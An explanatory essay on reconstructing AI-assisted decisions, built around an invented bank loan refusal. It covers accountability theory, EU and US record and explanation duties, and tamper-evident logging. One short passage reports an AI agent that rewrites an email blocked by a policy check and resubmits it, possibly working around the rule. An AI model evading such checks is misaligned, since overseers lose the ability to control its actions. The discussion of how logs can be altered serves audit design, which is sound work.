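# Reconstructing opaque algorithmic decisions: records, replay, measurement and thresholds for accountability

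## What it means to reconstruct an algorithmic decision

Reconstructing an algorithmic decision means finding out afterwards how an institution reached it: which data and model version produced the output, which rules the institution applied, what its staff did, and who is responsible for the result. Reconstruction is usually needed when a customer, supervisor, auditor or court questions a decision that someone has already acted on. By then, the institution may have replaced the system it used.

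Take an invented case. On 3 March 2025 a bank refuses a loan. A scoring model has rated the applicant's credit risk, a language model has summarised the applicant's documents, and a clerk has approved the refusal. The applicant challenges it in May 2026. Four retrainings and a change of vendor lie between the two dates. The ingredients are ordinary. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists both credit risk assessment and document summarisation among current uses of AI in finance. To answer the challenge, the bank would have to recover:

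- the applicant's data as they stood on 3 March 2025, without later corrections;
- the documents, the summary that the language model wrote from them, and the instructions and settings behind that summary;
- the scoring model as it was four retrainings ago, and the score it gave;
- the lending rules in force on the day, including the cut-off score and any exceptions;
- what the clerk saw and did, at what time, and with what authority;
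- the people who answered for each model, and whatever duty the former vendor still has to help.

One missing record can leave the others insufficient to explain a decision. If the bank has the score but has lost the summary, it cannot tell whether the clerk refused the loan because the language model misread a payslip.

### Reconstructibility and its three chains

The capacity to do all this is called reconstructibility. J. M. García-Maceiras's *Tolerance for Opacity* (February 2026), a paper on banking, defines it as an institution's capacity to retrieve, articulate and substantiate, after the event, the "causal, normative, and evidentiary chain" behind an AI-assisted decision, in a form it can defend before supervisors and courts. The paper accompanies *Response to Consultation*, a reply to the FSB from AEPROSER, a Spanish outsourcing association. Control theorists were already using the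 word to mean recovering a system's internal states from its outputs.

García-Maceiras is the association's president. CNMC's *AEPROSER*, an entry in the Spanish competition authority's register of interest groups, lists defending members' interests first among the association's aims. Those members sell outsourced services, which he identifies in his paper as one source of opacity. The paper is a conceptual argument about what banks should be able to do, and he reports no trial at any bank.

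He does not define the three adjectives separately, but the loan example suggests what they mean. The causal chain is what produced the output: the data, the summary, the model version, the score and the clerk's approval. The normative chain consists of the rules that applied, such as the cut-off score and the limits of the clerk's authority. The evidentiary chain is the proof of both, such as time-stamped logs and a stored copy of the model. Any of the three can fail on its own. If the clerk remembers the case perfectly but wrote nothing down, the bank knows the cause but cannot prove it. A bank that keeps every score but overwrites its lending policy at each revision cannot tell whether the applicant's score meant refusal in March 2025.

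Reconstructibility in this sense is a property of the institution and comes in degrees. It does not depend on one engineer who understands the model. It does not require the bank to publish its code, because the audience García-Maceiras has in mind is supervisors, courts and authorised internal bodies. The applicant is not part of that audience and, on this account, would benefit mostly through a court or regulator.

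In research on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, calling other software as they go), *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a closely related definition of "decision reconstructability" as the ability to recover the path that led to a decision. The paper compares two runs of a purchasing system that both end in approval, and so look identical to anyone who sees only the output. In the first run, the agent reads a current warning about the supplier, applies the valid policy, gets the budget confirmed and passes its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the second, the warning is out of date, the budget check times out, and an informal override produces the approval.

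They also give it a formal test. Let *a* be the act that puts a decision into effect, and *T* the graph of everything on record that led to it or followed from it. Then Recon(*T*, *a*) = 1 if and only if:

1. every required kind of antecedent appears among the things that led to *a*;
2. *T* contains the outcome, or marks it as still pending;
3. every constraint on timing, versions, authority and the like holds.

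The minimum list of antecedents has six entries. For the loan, these would be the application, the supporting documents, the lending rule, the model that ran, the clerk, and the grant of authority under which the clerk acted. The test separates the model's recommendation from the clerk's approval because only the approval affected the applicant.

The third condition does not suit a dispute well. Suppose the clerk had no authority to refuse loans of this size, and the bank has a complete record of the refusal. Pang and colleagues would class this as a "mechanism failure", distinct from a "capture failure", where something is missing from the record, but both score zero. The difference is large for a court. A bank that can show exactly how its clerk broke the rules has reconstructed the decision. García-Maceiras's definition fits that situation better because it concerns the institution's capacity,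 not whether it followed the rules.

### Neighbouring concepts

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand a model's behaviour or output. In May 2026 the bank's engineers could take the current scoring model, estimate how much each input contributes to a score, and tell the applicant that existing debts have a large effect. That explanation might be sound for the current model, but a different version scored the application. Even an explanation of the right version would cover only one component of the decision process. If the language model left a second income out of its summary and the clerk relied on that summary, the cause of the refusal lies outside the scoring model.

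Conversely, a bank might keep the exact version of a large neural network, its inputs, its score, the cut-off and the clerk's approval, while nobody can explain why the network scored the applicant as it did. García-Maceiras accepts such a system as reconstructible, provided that the bank can retrace the decision in enough detail for the duty at stake. He leaves to the context how much detail is enough. This is a weakness in the definition, because "this version returned this score" describes the causal chain in very little detail and will not satisfy an applicant who asks why.

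Traceability is narrower. For Pang and colleagues, it establishes where an item came from and which version it was. Whether the item was valid at the time and whether it applied to the case are separate questions. The bank may trace the refusal to a lending rule and show that the rule was in force on 3 March 2025. But if the rule covered only loans above a certain amount and this loan was smaller, the refusal had no basis in the rule, even though the trace was accurate.

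García-Maceiras uses "auditability" to mean that logs or technical traces are available. The bank could log every call to the scoring model and still be unable to connect the entries to a lending rule, a clerk and a responsible manager. Reconstruction means making those connections well enough to withstand hostile questioning.

Reconstruction is closest to reviewability, which *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) develops from English administrative law, the law under which courts control public bodies. With a few exceptions, such as discrimination, judges in these cases review how a decision was made rather than whether the outcome was right. They ask whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, got the facts right, avoided any appearance of bias, and did not hand the whole decision to someone else. A court can check much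 of this without understanding how a model works inside, by looking at the factors the designer chose, the training data, the inputs for the case, and the outputs on which a human relied. For example, if a clerk approved every refusal the scoring model proposed, a court could ask whether the clerk had handed the decision to the model.

Cobbe and colleagues borrow from public law the practice of examining the whole decision process, though they do not propose to hold private firms to public-law standards. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. At each stage, the people in charge should keep records that are accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever may demand an account. Their reviewability framework covers individual decisions as well as the process, so it overlaps heavily with reconstructibility. The two differ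 mainly in emphasis, since reviewability starts with the design of a process and its records, while reconstructibility is about what the institution can do with a given case when someone challenges it.

In the loan case, one could be possible without the other. The bank may have kept its procurement papers, impact assessment and test results, which let a regulator review how it chose and built the system, but lost the summary that the clerk read in March 2025. Or it may be able to retrace the refusal step by step but have no record of why it bought this scoring model. García-Maceiras describes the institutional link between model explanations and compliance paperwork as under-theorised. Cobbe and colleagues had covered much of this link five years earlier, but his bibliography does not include them.

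### Accountability needs more than a reconstruction

All these writers want records for the sake of accountability, a word now used for almost any good quality in an institution. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Much of the later work on algorithms adopts this definition.

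Giving an account has three stages. The actor informs the forum, the forum questions the information or the conduct, and the forum judges. Bovens insists that the actor must possibly face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but are often good at securing redress. By the same reasoning, transparency is not accountability, since a bank could publish its scoring model without any particular forum having to examine it.

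For the loan, the bank is the actor and a court, a supervisor or an ombudsman may be the forum. A reconstruction gives the bank what it needs to inform the forum and gives the forum something definite to question. It cannot create the forum, oblige the bank to appear or attach a consequence to the judgement. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, makes this point against the common view that the trouble with algorithms is their opacity. She treats accountability as a social practice, with actors, forums, shared norms and sanctions, and argues that much of this practice does not yet exist for algorithms. She also amends Bovens, whose account describes settled relationships in which both sides agree that the actor owes an explanation. Accountability may still be at stake if the bank denies owing the applicant anything, since repeated demands for an explanation are one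 way new obligations come about.

García-Maceiras calls reconstructibility the precondition for exercising accountability credibly. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) similarly treats causality as a prerequisite, since someone has to establish what caused an outcome before anyone can answer for it. This is right when the decision itself is being judged, because a court cannot say whether the bank reached the refusal properly without learning how the bank reached it.

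It is too strong as a claim about accountability in general. As Kacianka reports, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg separates the right to punish an agent for what it did from the right to punish it for failing to give an account. A forum with the second right can punish the bank for having nothing to show. In a policy statement that Johnson cites, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, similarly says that institutions should answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use even where nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms work. Whether the law puts this burden on the bank depends on the duties that apply to it.

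A decision can be completely reconstructed and still be unjust. Suppose the bank recovers everything on the list and finds that the right model ran on correct data, the rule was valid and the clerk had authority. If the model marked the applicant down for living in a district whose residents are mostly from one ethnic minority, the refusal may still be discriminatory. The reconstruction lets the applicant's lawyer see that the district was one of the inputs. García-Maceiras concedes that retracing a decision guarantees neither fairness nor non-discrimination, and Pang and colleagues likewise hold that correctness and fairness each need separate evidence.

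### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is whatever prevents someone entitled to know from finding out how a decision was made. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which Cobbe and colleagues extended from models to whole decision processes.

One reason an algorithmic decision can be opaque is secrecy. In an Australian case, an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it. Another reason is lack of expertise, since a loan applicant might receive the bank's code and be unable to read it. The third is complexity. The mathematics of machine learning does not match the way people reason, so even the engineers who built a bank's scoring model may not understand its decisions.

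Cobbe and colleagues add "unwitting" opacity to these, where the people in charge did not think to record something, such as whether the clerk opened the original documents or read only the summary. They also warn that disclosure can itself obscure. If a bank answers the challenge with thousands of pages of raw logs, the decision stays about as hidden as if the bank had sent nothing.

García-Maceiras sorts opacity by the place in the institution where it arises:

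- **Model opacity** lies in the architecture. The scoring model may be a deep neural network whose internal values correspond to nothing a loan officer would recognise.
- **Process opacity** lies in how the bank runs and documents the system. If the bank overwrote the March 2025 version at the next retraining, the decision is hard to retrace even if the model was a simple points table.
- **Accountability opacity** lies in the division of responsibility. The vendor built the model, the risk department set the cut-off and the clerk approved the result, and none of them can answer for the refusal as a whole.

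These categories are useful to a bank because each calls for a different repair. Process opacity is largely within the bank's control, so the bank cannot blame a missing model version on the nature of machine learning. The categories overlap, as he admits. A vendor that withholds the model's parameters both divides responsibility and makes the model harder to understand. The change of vendor in the loan case could have the same two effects and also cut off access to the old logs.

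He defines opacity as the degradation of reconstructibility, so more opacity means less reconstructibility by definition. This becomes a problem when he uses one to set a limit on the other. He replies that an institution can strengthen or weaken its capacity to reconstruct decisions independently of how opaque its systems are. That reply works only if opacity means the obstacles to reconstruction, such as complexity or missing logs, rather than the loss of capacity they cause.

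His three categories also don't include a separate one for deliberate secrecy, and he lists "strategic opacity introduced by commercial actors" among the things the scheme may leave out. A bank with a simple model, excellent records and one clearly responsible manager could therefore count as barely opaque, even though it sends the applicant in May 2026 only a two-line letter.

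## Deciding what must be recoverable, and for whom

Before a bank puts a scoring model into use, it has to work out who may demand an answer, what they may ask, how much detail they can expect and how long afterwards they may still ask. These requirements differ between rules, so a two-line letter may satisfy one and breach another. If the bank waits until the challenge arrives in May 2026, it will be too late to record what nobody recorded on 3 March 2025.

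These choices depend on each other. A supervisor who suspects discrimination wants a few comparable details about each of thousands of refusals. A court hearing this applicant's claim wants a detailed record of one refusal, including what was on the clerk's screen. The applicant may only want to know which facts counted against them, but may ask after the bank has deleted the documents.

Statutes and supervisory guidance partly determine what must be recoverable and for whom. Some require a log, which is a record of events that a system makes as it runs, and others require a reason for the decision. None of the rules discussed here expressly requires an institution to be able to reconstruct an individual decision, though several are hard to obey without that ability.

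### Logs and explanations under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to log automatically, throughout its life, events that help people spot risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This comes close to a decision record, but the article sets no such minimum for credit scoring. A bank could therefore log the time and status of every run and arguably comply without storing the model's inputs.

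Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider (here the vendor) and the deployer (the bank) each to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation required by EU financial services law. Six months from the refusal would have ended in September 2025, eight months before the challenge. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. If everyone kept to the minimum, the documentation describing the model would still exist years after the logs of this applicant's refusal had been deleted.

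The duty to keep logs covers only those "under their control", which matters when a vendor leaves. If the vendor ran the scoring model on its own servers, the vendor alone may have to keep those logs, so the bank needs a contract that lets it retrieve them.

Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on that person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right still applies if a clerk approved the decision, as long as the deployer decided on the basis of the system's output. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

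These duties may not apply to the language model. Article 6 exempts systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, unless they profile people, and a bank could argue that summarising documents is preparatory work. The summary might then be the only item in the loan case that the Act's logging rules do not cover.

None of this helps the applicant in the example. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, but it relies on that part to determine which systems are high-risk, so its force before December 2027 is doubtful. The high-risk rules mostly won't apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. A bank that only retrains its model on newer data could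 argue that the design hasn't changed.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to automated decision-making to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an account of the person's own case.

The EU Court of Justice answered in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025, four days before the invented refusal. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because the customer had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer more information, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act because it thought the company had already provided enough.

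The Court of Justice held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data to reach a specific result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough.

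This is a duty to give a reason, but the bank can hardly fulfil it without reconstructing the decision. The principles "actually applied" to this applicant were those of the March 2025 version. The bank cannot work out what a higher income would have changed without that version, or enough of it to recalculate the score.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may still not apply to the applicant's case, because they cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the bank will argue that a clerk approved this one. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The applicant can argue that the same holds where a clerk approves whatever the model proposes. The bank can reply that SCHUFA was a separate company from the lender, whereas here the bank both produced the score and made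 the decision.

The GDPR also doesn't specify how long to keep the material. It forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than their purpose requires, which a bank might cite to justify deleting the payslips. In *Rijkeboer* (2009), a case under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court held that the right of access must extend to the past. A Dutch rule allowed a municipality to delete year-old records of who had received someone's data, while it kept the data themselves for much longer. The Court considered one year too short unless keeping the records longer would be an excessive burden. Preparing for a possible legal claim can justify keeping records, but the bank has to choose a period and be able to defend it.

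For consumer loans, a clerk's involvement now matters less. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person takes the final decision. The consumer can obtain an explanation of the assessment, give their own view and ask for a review. These rules did not yet apply to a refusal in March 2025.

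### Reasons without models in the United States

An American applicant would rely on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under 12 CFR 1002.9, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that they must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a two-line letter could comply if it named the right factors.

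Suppose the language model left out the applicant's second income. The notice might give the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", a phrase from the regulation's sample form. That accurately describes what the bank considered. The applicant knows about both incomes and can see that something went wrong, but cannot tell where.

A companion rule, 12 CFR 1002.12, requires the lender to keep the application, the recorded information used to evaluate it, and the statement of reasons for 25 months after the notice. For this loan the period runs until April 2027, so the challenge comes in time. The summary would probably count as information used in the evaluation, but the rule does not mention the model version. An applicant has five years to sue under the Act, almost three years longer than the lender must keep the file.

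Guidance on model risk might have filled that gap. For 15 years the main American text was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7, which called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the same guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

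The new section on documentation is two sentences long and mentions continuity of operations, tracking exceptions and repairing models. The rest of the guidance covers developing, validating, monitoring and inventorying models, and does not require a log, a reason or a reconstruction of any single decision. The guidance is also unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

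The guidance covers only part of the loan decision. It applies to the scoring model, and the Federal Reserve applies the same principles to a vendor's model even if the vendor withholds the code. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it does not cover the language model. It probably does not cover a simple cut-off rule either, because its definition of a model leaves out deterministic rules that rest on no statistical or economic theory. The regulators plan to request information on generative and agentic AI, according to a consultancy briefing, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

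### The Financial Stability Board's consultation

The FSB's consultation report of 10 June 2026 proposes 12 non-binding sound practices. The documentation it describes covers a whole "use case", such as credit scoring, rather than individual decisions. A bank would record which models it uses and why it chose them, where the data come from, who is responsible, what the system depends on and what testing has found. An investigator could learn a good deal about the scoring system from these records, but nothing about what happened to one applicant.

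For generative AI, the report also suggests that institutions keep successive versions of their prompts (the instructions given to a language model) and configurations, so that they can return to an earlier one. If a vendor controls these, the institution should secure timely information by contract. Restoring the March 2025 configuration would be a large part of reconstructing the summary, but the bank would also need the applicant's original documents. The FSB recommends these measures for managing risk and warns that returning to an earlier version can be impossible for some systems.

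AEPROSER asked the board to use its glossary to distinguish explainability from the wider capacity to reconstruct decisions under scrutiny. It also proposed a case study of a disputed credit, underwriting or fraud decision, in which the institution must defend a specific outcome. Both requests concern individual decisions, which the board's documentation of use cases does not cover. Other respondents worried more about new obligations. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the board to keep to principles and objected to the board's practices and case studies being turned into prescriptive rules.

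The final report appeared on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), an article on a technology news site, the revisions added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third parties. Reconstructibility is not among the 12 practices DIGIT lists, and the article mentions no new distinction between it and explainability. The added material on documentation may have moved toward that distinction, but there is no sign that the board adopted AEPROSER's term.

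### Whether the applicant belongs in the audience

García-Maceiras does not include the applicant among the recipients of a reconstruction, but the response from his association, AEPROSER, twice lists customers among those to whom an institution may have to justify an outcome. AEPROSER also attached his monograph *The Banking Risk of AI Explanation* (January 2026), which sorts explanations by recipient: other machines, engineers, supervisors, the corporation and clients. The most coherent reading is that clients receive an explanation and authorities receive the reconstruction.

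One reason for such a division is that a complete decision record may contain other people's data and a vendor's confidential material. Another is that few applicants could understand raw logs. The FSB likewise recommends different information for customers, auditors, board members and authorities, according to what each needs and can understand.

Applicants know things that nobody else in the process knows. If the summary omitted a second income, a supervisor could check the record and find the right model version, a valid rule and a clerk with proper authority. The refusal would look sound unless the supervisor also reread the original documents. The applicant would recognise the mistake on seeing the income figure the bank had used.

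Applicants also start most of the proceedings that, according to García-Maceiras, are meant to benefit them. They need some idea of what happened to decide whether a claim is worth bringing. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet*, tying the right to an explanation to the person's GDPR right to express a view and contest the decision. Cobbe and colleagues' standard, that records should be comprehensible to whoever may demand an account, would also cover the applicant.

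The FSB takes a middle position. It counts an appeal by a customer who suspects bias in an AI-enabled loan refusal as a form of human oversight, but it does not expect institutions to disclose their use of AI in every case. An applicant who does not know about the language model will not suspect that it misread a payslip.

On balance, decisions should be recoverable for applicants too, and the law in the EU and the United States already gives them a right to reasons in many cases. Applicants need an account that they can check against what they know, but not the whole record. An authority needs to be able to check that account against the record.

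### Trade secrets and gaming

Lenders' two standard objections to giving applicants more information are that it would expose trade secrets and that applicants would use it to game the system. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that courts and regulators should not take either claim at face value.

Cofone and Strandburg start from the principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has their own interests and is hard to watch. They treat those who make algorithmic decisions, including private firms, as agents of the public, though to varying degrees. A lender that controls what others learn about its model can use a plausible reason for secrecy to hide a biased or careless design. A bank might object that its directors answer to shareholders and that it never agreed to act for the public. Even if that is right,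 a party with something to hide should not be the only judge of what it may hide.

They define gaming narrowly, as socially undesirable behaviour that wins someone a favourable decision they do not merit. If an applicant learns that debts count heavily and pays some off, that is a legitimate improvement. Moving the debts into a relative's name for a month would be gaming. When disclosure makes gaming easier, applicants waste effort on it and the score becomes less informative. But some of the studies they cite find that transparency can make a model more accurate even when people respond strategically.

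Cofone and Strandburg would examine a system's "error profile", the distribution of its errors across groups and types of outcome, to find out when secrecy is hiding a problem. If a model wrongly refuses far more people than it wrongly accepts, or if its mistakes fall mostly on one group, they would presume that the lender must disclose more, and let the lender rebut that presumption. Error rates don't reveal the formula or how to cheat it, so lenders have little justification for withholding them.

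The test is hard to apply in lending because a bank learns whether the people it accepted repay, but not whether those it refused would have repaid. It therefore cannot count its wrongful refusals directly, only how often it refuses each group. Cofone and Strandburg also treat large differences in outcomes as a warning sign, though such differences may reflect real differences in income or debt.

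Their other main proposal is to fit disclosure to the recipient. Competitors may exploit a trade secret, while an applicant usually wants to correct a mistake or do better next time. Regulators can therefore order disclosure in stages, in part, or through an intermediary. They argue that even where gaming or copying is a real risk, a decision-maker can ordinarily disclose the characteristics of the training data and the main design parameters.

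Most of this concerns disclosure about whole systems, and the gaming objection is weaker still for one past refusal. The applicant cannot change the application of March 2025, and the model that scored it is four versions old. The risk is that the applicant games the next application, especially if the bank states exactly how much more income would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice's suggestion might lead it to do. But that figure helps only applicants who can fake their income without the bank noticing, and the bank can check their documents. Thousands of applicants might map a model in some detail by pooling their explanations, but that is a better reason to make explanations less precise than to refuse them.

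In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision generally ruled out access when a trade secret was at risk, and the Court held that national law may not do this. The procedure takes the final decision about secrecy away from the company and resembles the mediated disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend.

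It also depends on the company having the information. If the former vendor kept the model's parameters, the bank may have nothing to submit. When it signed the contract, the bank should have secured access to them for at least as long as an applicant could bring a claim.

### What the bank has to keep

The table applies these rules to the refusal of 3 March 2025, with an EU and a US version where they differ. The third column includes some items that no statute names, because the bank could not answer the question without them. One decision record can serve every row if the bank keeps it for the longest period it can justify and restricts who may see which parts.

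| Who asks | What they may ask | What the bank needs to keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant, in the EU | How did the bank actually use my data to reach this result? | The data and documents as they stood, the summary, the score, the cut-off, the March 2025 model version, and evidence of the clerk's part | The GDPR sets no fixed period; the bank should choose one that covers likely claims |
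| The applicant, in the US | What were the principal reasons for the refusal? | The application, the information used to evaluate it (probably including the summary), and the statement of reasons | 25 months after the notice, until April 2027 |
| A data protection authority or court in the EU, if the bank claims a trade secret | What is the material that the bank wants to withhold? | Model documentation and parameters, including those held by the former vendor | As long as the applicant can still demand an explanation |
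| A court hearing a discrimination claim | Did the applicant's district or ethnicity affect the refusal, and who approved it? | The whole decision record, and comparable refusals and approvals | Until the time limit for claims expires: five years under the US Act, until March 2030; set by national law in the EU |
| A banking supervisor | Which model was in use, who had validated it, and who was responsible? | The model inventory, version history, validation reports, logs and allocation of duties | The US guidance sets no period; from December 2027, the AI Act requires at least six months for the logs of systems it covers |
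| Internal audit | Did the clerk follow the lending rules and stay within their authority? | The rules in force on the day, the clerk's authority, and times and notes of what the clerk did | The bank's own policy, at least as long as outsiders can bring a challenge |

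## Keeping the records a reconstruction needs

Some of the evidence about the refusal of 3 March 2025 will survive whatever the bank does. The applicant probably still has the payslips, and the credit committee's minutes should show the cut-off score. Other evidence exists only if the bank's software stores it on the day, such as what a language model wrote and whether the clerk opened the original documents. Without those records, nobody can reliably work out either one in May 2026, 14 months later.

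### What to capture at the moment of decision

The bank should first store the application and documents exactly as they arrived. Other software usually reads the payslips, converts them into a monthly income and fills in any blanks, and the scoring model receives only the result. The bank should store these converted figures too, because it needs both records to tell whether a wrong income came from the applicant or from the conversion.

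Software assembled the language model's prompt from a template, the applicant's documents and perhaps passages retrieved from the lending policy. The bank should keep the assembled text, because the template does not show which passages the software retrieved that day. It should also keep the settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and any limit on length, which might have cut off the last payslip. A vendor can update a model without changing its name, so the bank should record the most specific version number available.

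The software may also call outside services, such as a credit bureau, and the record should include each query and the data that came back. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on AI agents, describes a log that shows a database call but leaves out both. Failed attempts belong in the record too. In another of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second try. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether the agent worked around the rule.

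Permissions change, so a current staff list does not show what the clerk was authorized to do in March 2025. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes storing the whole chain of delegation with each decision, showing who passed authority to whom and what each of them could do at the time. In the loan case, the chain might run from the credit committee to a branch manager to the clerk. The record would also include the policy clauses behind the decision and whether the systems that had to carry it out did so.

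To reconstruct the clerk's part in the decision, the bank needs to know what appeared on the screen, which documents the clerk opened, what the clerk entered, and when. The clocks of all the components have to agree. Otherwise, if the summary is stamped 10:43 and the approval 10:41, the bank can't tell whether the clerk approved the refusal before the summary existed or one of the clocks was wrong.

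The table shortens the loan record and uses an invented score and cut-off. "System only" marks entries that cannot be confirmed from outside the system that produced them.

| Field | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Application and documents as received | The applicant's copies |
| Inputs after conversion | A fresh conversion of the originals |
| Credit bureau query and reply | The bureau's own log |
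| Prompt as assembled, with retrieved passages | The archived template, documents and lending policy |
| Language model version and settings | **System only**, if the vendor ran the model |
| The summary | **System only** |
| Any reasons the language model gave for its summary | **System only** |
| Scoring model version | The release log of the team that installs models |
| Score: 583 | A replay, if the bank kept the version |
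| Cut-off: 600, and the lending rule in force | The credit committee's minutes |
| The clerk's authority | The staff access register |
| The clerk's approval, and the documents opened | Login and document-store logs |
| Time of each step | **System only**, unless an outside service stamps the record |

A "system only" entry may well be accurate, but if the vendor's server reports the wrong model version, the bank will store the mistake and have no way to notice it.

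One partial remedy is to put separate software between the AI system and whatever it acts on. Nian and colleagues report tests of such a layer, called Aegis, which intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy, and records the arguments, output, time and policy decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a weak reason not to log. A similar layer at the bank could keep a second copy of the summary on its way to the clerk, but the bank could not tell from it which model the vendor had run.

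### Protecting the record from alteration

Once the applicant has complained, the bank has a motive to alter its record in its own favor. Nian and colleagues rank protection against this on four levels. At level 0, someone can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, the log accepts additions but no deletions or reordering. Level 2 links the entries by hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures. Only two of the approaches to auditing and controlling agents that they surveyed would reveal tampering.

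A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

h₂ = H(record 2, h₁), h₃ = H(record 3, h₂), and so on.

If someone edits record 2, its hash no longer matches the one built into record 3. This reveals tampering by someone who can change only one entry, but someone who controls the whole log can edit the record and then recalculate every later hash. A bare chain also cannot show that someone has deleted the most recent records, because no remaining record refers to them.

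Tallam measured that second weakness in a simulation of 2,000 trials, each deleting one record from a random position in a log. The bare chain revealed 88.2% of the deletions and missed those at the end. When the software also kept a periodic attestation of the latest hash, it caught all of them. The 88.2% rate is a poor guide to real tampering, because a random deletion rarely hits the last record of a long log, while somebody hiding a recent decision would remove the end on purpose. An attestation helps only if the bank cannot rewrite it, for instance because an outside party holds a copy, and it does not cover records added after it was made.

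A digital signature proves that the holder of a secret key signed exactly this content, but not when they signed it or whether it is true. If the bank holds the key, it can write a new record in May 2026, date it March 2025 and sign it validly. Anyone who steals the key can do the same. An independent time-stamping service can show that a record existed on a given date by signing its hash that day, without seeing the record itself.

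*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposes another tool, the cryptographic commitment, which lets an institution commit to a record without revealing it. Before using the scoring model, the bank hashes the model file together with a secret random number and deposits the hash, which reveals nothing about the model, with its supervisor. If a court later asks for the model, the bank hands over the file and the number, and the court recomputes the hash. If the two hashes match, the bank had this exact file on the day of the deposit.

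This helps a bank protect a trade secret, but it does not prove that the bank used the model on this applicant. A bank could deposit commitments to five models and later open whichever one suits its case. Each decision record therefore has to name one commitment, and someone has to check that the committed model returns the recorded score. The bank must also keep the model file, because nobody can rebuild a lost model from its hash.

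All of these techniques protect a record only after somebody applies them. If the logging software left out the second query to the credit bureau, a signed and chained record will preserve the omission.

### Whether the record can settle a question

A secure log may still lack the one field that matters. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions for an audit to reach a defensible verdict, which they call dimensions of auditability. For the loan they would be:

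- **Action recoverability:** the record shows the queries, score and refusal in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** it includes retries, failures, approvals and handovers as well as the final step.
- **Policy checkability:** it has the fields someone needs to decide whether the bank followed its rules.
- **Responsibility attribution:** it links the refusal to the clerk, the models and whoever delegated authority to them.
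- **Evidence integrity:** an auditor can detect later changes.

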